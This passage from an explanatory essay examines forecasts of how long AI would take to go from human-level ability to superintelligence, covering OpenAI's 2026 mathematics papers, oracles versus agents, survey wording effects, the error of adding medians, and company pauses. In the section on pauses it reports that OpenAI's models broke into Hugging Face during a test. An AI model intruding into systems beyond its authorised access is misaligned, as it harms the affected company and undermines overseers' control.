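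- About 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).
- OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch reported, because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it.
- OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, to correct proofs and clarify claims.
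- The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but a mathematician still has to check that this is the statement the paper claims to prove. If the typed version accidentally leaves out the hard case, a valid proof of it doesn't solve the original problem.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, though he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. If he is right, a single model has answered hundreds of open questions across more fields than any one mathematician could work in, and it already looks like a superhuman oracle for mathematics.

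The results look less impressive when compared with the number of problems posed. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, so the 372 groups of published results correspond to about one problem in eleven. The real success rate could be higher, since OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. If the Navier–Stokes claim holds up, five Millennium Prize problems would remain, and the collection includes no solution to any of them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also release the problems the model failed to solve, which would make the model's limits much easier to judge.

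Some of the answers are also hard to use. Information Age describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Yudkowsky warned in 2012 that explaining an answer to people could be harder than it sounds, and a correct proof that no expert can follow is a good example. A computer can confirm that the result is true, but mathematicians won't learn a method they can apply elsewhere.

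Mathematics is also about the best case for an early oracle, because the AI needs no new data and a computer can check much of its work. One of the researchers behind OpenAI's olympiad mathematics model told Scientific American that the tasks people associate with AGI will be more loosely specified and harder to judge as right or wrong. Rapid progress in proving theorems is good evidence that narrow oracles can advance far ahead of other AI, but much weaker evidence that an oracle for medicine, politics and engineering is close.

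### Why the lead could be short

Answers to most questions about the world are harder to check than answers in mathematics. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI forecast of whether a new research initiative would halve the frequency of colds by 2040. The forecast cost $8, took five minutes and cited 212 sources. But nobody can check it until 2040, and perhaps not even then, because the United States doesn't routinely measure how many people catch colds.

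An oracle can't make up for missing evidence by thinking harder. Suppose researchers ask which of three nasal sprays would prevent the most colds, and the existing studies are consistent with any of them being best. The oracle can give sensible probabilities, but someone has to run a trial to find out, and that might take a winter. Developers would face the same delay when training the oracle on such questions, because they need to know which of its answers were right.

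Whether this delays the milestone depends on what people expect from a superintelligent oracle. If it only has to judge the available evidence much better than human experts do, it can answer "probably the second spray" and still qualify. If it has to give the correct answer, it may have to wait for the same experiments as everyone else, and an agent that could run those experiments would have an advantage.

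A stronger reason to doubt that an oracle would arrive long before an agent is that most of the fast routes to superintelligence depend on agents. The forecasting models with the shortest intervals between human-level AI and superintelligence start from AI that can take over the programming or the research at an AI company. These systems run experiments and act on the results thousands of times, without waiting for a person to read each answer.

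Agents do much of the question-answering in these forecasts too. In the early part of *AI 2027*, coding systems take instructions over a workplace messaging service and change the code themselves, while "research agents" spend half an hour searching the internet to answer a single question. The research agents get their answers by acting, though a user who reads only the final answer might call them oracles.

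If a forecaster expects a superintelligent oracle within two years of weak AGI because AI will speed up AI research, they are therefore relying on agents to build it. Those agents would already be extremely capable by the time they succeeded. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast, only five months separate a superintelligent AI researcher from superintelligence at every cognitive task. An oracle that answered questions brilliantly in every field would probably arrive during those months or at the end of them, so it would precede a superintelligent agent by a few months at most.

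The oracle's lead over the agent could be longer if progress is slower and more uneven. Companies might spend ten years with AI that answers scientific questions better than any expert but still handles long projects badly. Recent results in mathematics make this easier to imagine than it was in 2025. But it would also mean a long interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, because AI that can't manage long projects can't take over AI research.

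### What if people built only oracles?

If short intervals depend on agents, superintelligence of either kind might take longer to arrive in a world with only oracles, because people would still have to carry out the research that the oracles recommended.

For example, suppose AI researchers spend 40% of their time working out what to do and 60% doing it. An oracle that instantly answered every question about what to do would save the first 40%, making research about 1.7 times as fast. If its advice also halved the number of experiments researchers needed, research would be about 3.3 times as fast. Progress that would take people twenty years alone would then take six, compared with two if agents made research ten times as fast.

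Whether the oracle arrives first depends on how much work it leaves for people. In AI research it could leave very little, because an answer can be a complete program. A researcher could ask for code to train a better model, run it, and paste the results into the next question. If the research involved a few long experiments, a person doing this might hardly slow it down. With thousands of short experiments a day, people would be the bottleneck again, and their employers would have the incentive Gwern described to remove them from the process.

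People could keep up for longer by running the oracle's code without reading it, but they would lose most of the safety they wanted from an oracle, because its answers would take effect almost as directly as an agent's actions. Understanding each program before running it would preserve that safety but take longer. Some would consider the slower pace an advantage, since it would leave more time to notice problems.

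There appears to be no published estimate of how long superintelligence would take in a world with only oracles. Forecasters answering Barnett's question were free to assume that companies would keep building agents, and the quantitative models don't cover an oracle-only world either. To adapt one of these models, researchers would need to know how much of AI research people could hand over to a system that only gives answers, and how many experiments better answers would make unnecessary. AI companies' published figures on their own use of AI don't separate advice from work the AI carries out itself.

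## Why do the forecasts differ so widely?

Forecasts of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence run from a few months to several decades. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how AI research works, but also because they pick different milestones, answer differently worded questions and make different assumptions about pauses and regulation. Readers can also misinterpret the forecasts by adding up medians, which usually gives the wrong total.

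### One timeline, six intervals

Suppose a forecaster called Dana expects the following:

- 2027: a single AI system passes the four tests for weak AGI.
- 2032: AI can do all the work of AI research.
- 2034: AI greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains, which makes it superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.
- 2036: machines can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers, which is HLMI as AI Impacts defines it.
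- 2037: AI can match the best people at every task, which makes it superintelligent by Metaculus's definition.

| Start | To superintelligence, Bostrom (2034) | To superintelligent AI, Metaculus (2037) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI (2027) | 7 years | 10 years |
| Full automation of AI research (2032) | 2 years | 5 years |
| HLMI (2036) | −2 years | 1 year |

If a newspaper reported that one expert expected the transition to take ten years and another expected two, both experts could be Dana.

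Forecasts with similar numbers can also disagree, because they start from different milestones. In July 2026 the Metaculus median for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 28 months, and Lifland's median from the automated coder to superintelligence is 24 months. But an automated coder is much harder to build than a weak AGI, which only has to pass the four tests. If the automated coder came two years after weak AGI, the Metaculus median would leave roughly four months to get from there to superintelligence, compared with Lifland's 24.

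Some writers measure takeoff by economic growth instead of AI's abilities. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. The same takeoff could also fit within the "months or years" that Bostrom called moderate.

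RAND concludes that different definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement about AGI, but not all of it. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### Every task or every occupation

The AI Impacts surveys asked about human-level AI in two ways. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked 774 researchers the same question about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116.

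An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do everything a surgeon does can do a surgeon's job. The occupation milestone should therefore come no later than the task milestone, but researchers predict it will come 69 years later.

Slow adoption by employers can't explain this, because respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. RAND's review, drafted mostly by language models and then checked by people, wrongly says that the occupation milestone also requires economic deployment.

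The gap has appeared in every round. The figures for the latest one come from Portfolio.

| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Respondents may be reacting to the wording, or they may underestimate how closely tasks and occupations are connected. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question also came at the end of a series, after respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

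That series seems the most likely of these to have a big effect, since someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will have it in mind when asked about all jobs. The assumption about science could explain a gap of decades only if respondents expected a very serious disruption. But the surveys can't separate the effects, because the two questions differed in all these ways at once.

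The forecasts also depended on the format of the answer. Researchers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when they named the year themselves, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article on the record of AI forecasts, Alexander suggests that many respondents make up an answer on the spot, because they work on things like robot arms and have never needed a view on human-level AI. The 2023 survey gives this some support, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

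In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) treats the task and occupation questions as different measurements of the same thing. His combined forecast for 2023 gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that others have reported the task date far more widely than the occupation date, so the public has mostly heard the earlier date.

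The combined figure comes from sharply divided respondents, though. Adamczewski looked at how likely each respondent thought it was that machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100. He found one large group near 0% and another near 100%, so a median reflects the views of hardly any of them.

The wording problem probably affects the interval as well, because the survey's question defines the interval's start by tasks and its end by professions. The median answer, a 60% chance within 30 years, is hard to reconcile with the direct forecasts, which put the automation of all occupations 69 years after HLMI, even though that sounds like an easier milestone. Comparing medians could explain some of this mismatch, but the mismatch is still a reason not to rely heavily on the 60%.

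### Adding two medians

In late October 2025, the Metaculus medians were as follows:

- Weak AGI would arrive on 27 September 2027.
- Superintelligent AI would follow about 33 months after weak AGI.
- The first general AI system would arrive in June 2033.

Metaculus showed the first date on a page that also listed Barnett's oracle question. Two days later, it showed the other two forecasts beside Anthony's question on weak AGI. Adding 33 months to September 2027 gives June 2030, so superintelligent AI would seem to arrive three years before general AI. That makes no sense, because a superintelligent AI, by Metaculus's definition, can do anything people could do in 2021, including pass every test for general AI.

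It is a mistake to add the medians of two successive waits to get the median of the total. Suppose the waits are independent, and each is equally likely to last 1, 2 or 9 years. Each has a median of 2 years, but five of the nine possible combinations include at least one 9-year wait, so the median total is 10 years, not 4. When either stage could be long, a long delay is more likely to occur somewhere in the two stages than in a given one.

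The Metaculus forecasts have long tails like this. To estimate the median of their sum, one can fit a lognormal distribution to each, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the waiting time. It rules out negative waits and allows very long ones. Measured from 28 October 2025, the wait for weak AGI has a median of 23 months and quartiles of about 5.4 and 67 months. The wait after weak AGI has a median of 32.8 months and quartiles of 9.5 and 135 months.

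Each curve keeps the forecast's median, and its spread comes from the ratio of the upper quartile to the lower one. The standard deviations of the natural logarithms are then about 1.86 and 1.97. The median of the total depends on how the two waits are related:

| Relationship between the two waits | Median total | Superintelligent AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | About 98 months | End of 2033 |
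| Correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms | About 78 months | April 2032 |
| Perfectly correlated | About 56 months | June 2030 |

If the waits are independent, superintelligent AI arrives about six months after general AI, and the contradiction disappears. If a long wait for weak AGI is always followed by an equally unusual wait, the medians can be added and the contradiction remains in full.

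The correlation is probably between zero and one. The AI Futures Project's model links earlier automation to a faster takeoff, which suggests some positive correlation, though Kokotajlo has doubts about that link. With a correlation of 0.5, superintelligent AI would still arrive about a year too early.

Another weakness of the calculation is that a lognormal curve doesn't quite match the forecasts. A curve with a different spread on each side of the median matches all the quartiles. If the waits are independent, it gives a total of about 92 months, or June 2033, the same month as the forecast for general AI. The total also isn't any one group's view, because the two questions have partly different forecasters. But the calculation does show that adding medians can produce most of a three-year contradiction even if every forecaster is consistent.

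### Forecasts with and without pauses

Forecasters can also disagree about what people will do. Davidson's guess of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence and his later estimates with Houlden both assume that nobody deliberately slows down. The Metaculus question has no such condition, so its forecasters should allow for pauses, regulation and wars.

This can make a large difference to a median. Suppose two people both think that superintelligence would take one year at full speed, and that a government-imposed pause would add ten years. One gives a pause a 40% chance, so her median is one year. The other gives it a 60% chance, so his median is 11 years. Their medians are ten years apart, even though they agree about the technology and differ by only 20 percentage points on the chance of a pause.

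AI companies paused some of their work in 2026. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr describes how worries grew after OpenAI revealed in July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he was open to slowing development, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for a slowdown.

By then both companies had paused some of their training. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training again and said it would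 resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

These pauses are short compared with most forecasts of the interval. A two-week pause adds about 4% to a one-year takeoff and 0.4% to a ten-year one. The pauses show that companies will sometimes stop when something goes wrong, but they are weak evidence about whether a company would stop for a year if superintelligence seemed close.

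Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people, roughly 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies, how big a lead a company would have over its rivals when it fully automated its AI research. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the typical answer was about three months. The audience thought the company would give up only a third of that lead to develop AI more safely. If they are right, a single company that voluntarily slowed down would lengthen the interval by about a month, and a longer delay would need an agreement between companies or government action.

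It's also easy to mistake a proposal for a forecast. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes how people could avoid a catastrophe caused by AI. The group presents it as an exercise in strategy, and according to Qubit its authors still think companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. The date in the title doesn't mean the group has pushed its forecast back 13 years since *AI 2027*.

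Forecasts can also affect policy. If a forecast of a six-month takeoff were widely believed, governments might impose a pause that prevents it, or investors might pay for chips that make it more likely. RAND therefore recommends asking conditional questions, such as how long progress would take under a certain policy. The answers would separate views about AI from views about politics and help a government see what its choices might change.

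### Disagreement about AI research itself

Even people who agreed on the milestones, the wording and the politics would still expect different intervals, because they would disagree about r, the returns to research, and about whether a shortage of chips or the tasks AI can't do would hold progress back. Tadepalli's data are compatible with values of r on either side of the threshold for accelerating progress.

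RAND distinguishes three views of takeoff. On the gradual view, AI will speed up research slightly, then moderately, then dramatically, and people will see the effects of each step before the next. On the rapid view, AI that does most AI research could make years of progress in weeks or months, possibly inside a company before outsiders notice. On the bottleneck view, superintelligence could still take a decade or more after research is fully automated.

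People who hold these views also draw on different historical comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the slow spread of electric motors, and the AI Futures Project points to how quickly AI passed through the human range of ability in other fields. Neither comparison fits perfectly. A motor couldn't help design a better motor, and a program that improves quickly at a board game learns from clear rules and immediate results, which much of AI research lacks.

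Recent data on ordinary work fit the gradual view better than sudden jumps. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well AI did text-based tasks from their jobs. AI's success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was broad and continuous, with little sign of sudden gains on narrow groups of tasks.

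But these data come from a time when AI did much less AI research than it does now. Both sides would expect smooth progress up to 2025, before any feedback became strong. Steady improvement can also be fast, and Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if the trend continues.

People also disagree about whether today's methods can produce superintelligence at all. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the Cybernews survey, says 69.6% of respondents thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough. For AGI the figure was 52.4%, according to Playtech. At least one respondent in six therefore thought superintelligence needed a breakthrough but didn't say the same of AGI. For them, the interval between the two depends on how long the breakthrough takes and whether AI built with existing methods could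 find it. Some researchers doubt that it could. If they are right, adding millions of AI researchers might not help much.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied a related debate, about AI's risk to human survival, by using language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed on the current state of the technology, but not on how fast its abilities would grow or whether people could recover from failures.

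The guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of experts, and the study was about risk, not the length of takeoff. But it suggests why new measurements of today's AI often don't change anyone's mind. Both sides can accept a measurement and still disagree about what will happen next.

### What would separate the camps?

The share of AI research that AI does is an obvious thing to watch, but it can mislead. RAND points out that companies might need more and more automation just to keep up the current pace, since improvements get harder to find. Anthropic's figure for the work that Claude leads could rise from 26% to 80% without progress getting any faster. Several other observations would be more informative:

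- **The time AI software takes to double in efficiency.** If it keeps shrinking as AI takes over more research, after allowing for extra chips and staff, the rapid view becomes more likely. If it stays the same while AI does nearly all the work, the bottleneck view does.
- **Progress during a shortage of chips.** On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects the world to run short of computing power around 2028. If AI labour kept growing and progress continued at the same rate, research would depend less on chips than many people think.
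- **Month-long research projects.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study that asked how likely AI was to make six years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in two years. Superforecasters gave 8% and experts in AI forecasting gave 20%. For scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%. This was presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts had started higher, so much of the gap between the groups may be about whether AI will soon manage such projects.
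- **Unfamiliar problems.** RAND suggests watching whether AI from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle new kinds of problem that take many steps. If such systems still failed on them, a breakthrough would look more necessary.

AI companies hold much of the best evidence on all four measures. RAND suggests that they could share it with regulators or independent evaluators through a trusted group. If takeoff lasts ten years, people can watch these measures and adjust their plans, but if it lasts six months, the evidence needed to settle the argument may arrive after the important decisions have been made.

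### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

On a prediction market that uses real money, betting on a distant event ties up a trader's money for years. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2050 if superintelligence has arrived by then, and a trader in 2026 thinks this is 90% likely. If she can earn 4% a year elsewhere, the contract is worth only about 35 cents to her. Unless the market pays interest, the contract's price could be far below the probability traders assign to the event. RAND adds that few people trade on such questions, so a wealthy trader with a stake in AI could move the price.

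Metaculus doesn't have this problem, because its forecasters compete for points. But they have little reason to spend hours improving a forecast if they may never see the score. The scoring may also bias forecasts towards short waits. Today's forecasters won't be around to lose points if superintelligence comes 80 years after weak AGI, but they will be if it comes after ten months. Someone who cared only about points would therefore ignore the long waits. There is no sign that forecasters on this question do so, and many probably care about being right for its own sake.

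Nobody has a track record of forecasting the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, so the best available test is how the same groups have done on other questions about AI. Alexander graded the 32 milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, such as writing a good school history essay. By 2023, researchers had been too early on six and too late on six. Their dates were the ones by which they gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached, so good forecasts should be too early about as often as too late.

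The 2022 round asked about the same milestones, but its forecasts were much less accurate. AI reached nine of them earlier than the researchers expected and none later. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of this happening so soon. Some had already been reached before the survey. For example, a poker program beat top professionals in 2019, but the researchers in 2022 expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, though the median forecasts for those had been between four and ten years.

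Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as "about five years", and give the same answer whenever anyone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for a typical milestone moved about three years later. It would have moved six years if forecasters had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept the same date. The 2016 researchers may therefore have been partly lucky, because AI happened to reach the moderately hard milestones in about the number of years they usually gave.

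A more recent example is mathematics, where the median researcher in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and in 2022 expected it in 2037. If OpenAI's results from 2026 hold up, these dates were about 40 and 11 years too late. The researchers' estimate of a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI has not changed, which could reflect a stable opinion or just a number that sounds cautious.

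Metaculus has a better record, though mostly on short questions. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts scored better than a simple statistical rule, by 1.25 across all the questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. Metaculus's long-range forecasts have been less steady. Its date for weak AGI started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years and then dropped again in the spring of 2022. Alexander could find no good reason for the rise.

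RAND cites a study in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 older predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They couldn't distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Many put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, although the data were limited.

Discussion doesn't reliably resolve disagreements between forecasters. In a tournament on threats to human survival, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate. RAND notes that superforecasters know more about forecasting and AI researchers know more about AI, and there is no evidence on which kind of knowledge matters more for predicting AGI.

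Alexander doesn't conclude that such forecasts are worthless. Even the 2022 researchers did slightly better than chance at guessing which milestones AI would reach first. He warns against treating a poor record as evidence that superintelligence must come later, or sooner, than forecast, a mistake people often make after rejecting a forecast as unreliable.

Evidence about who forecasts AI well is improving. According to Insider.gr, the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for numerical predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time. People who do well on questions about 2027 or 2028 will have earned some trust in their other AI forecasts, though mostly in those about the years before takeoff starts.
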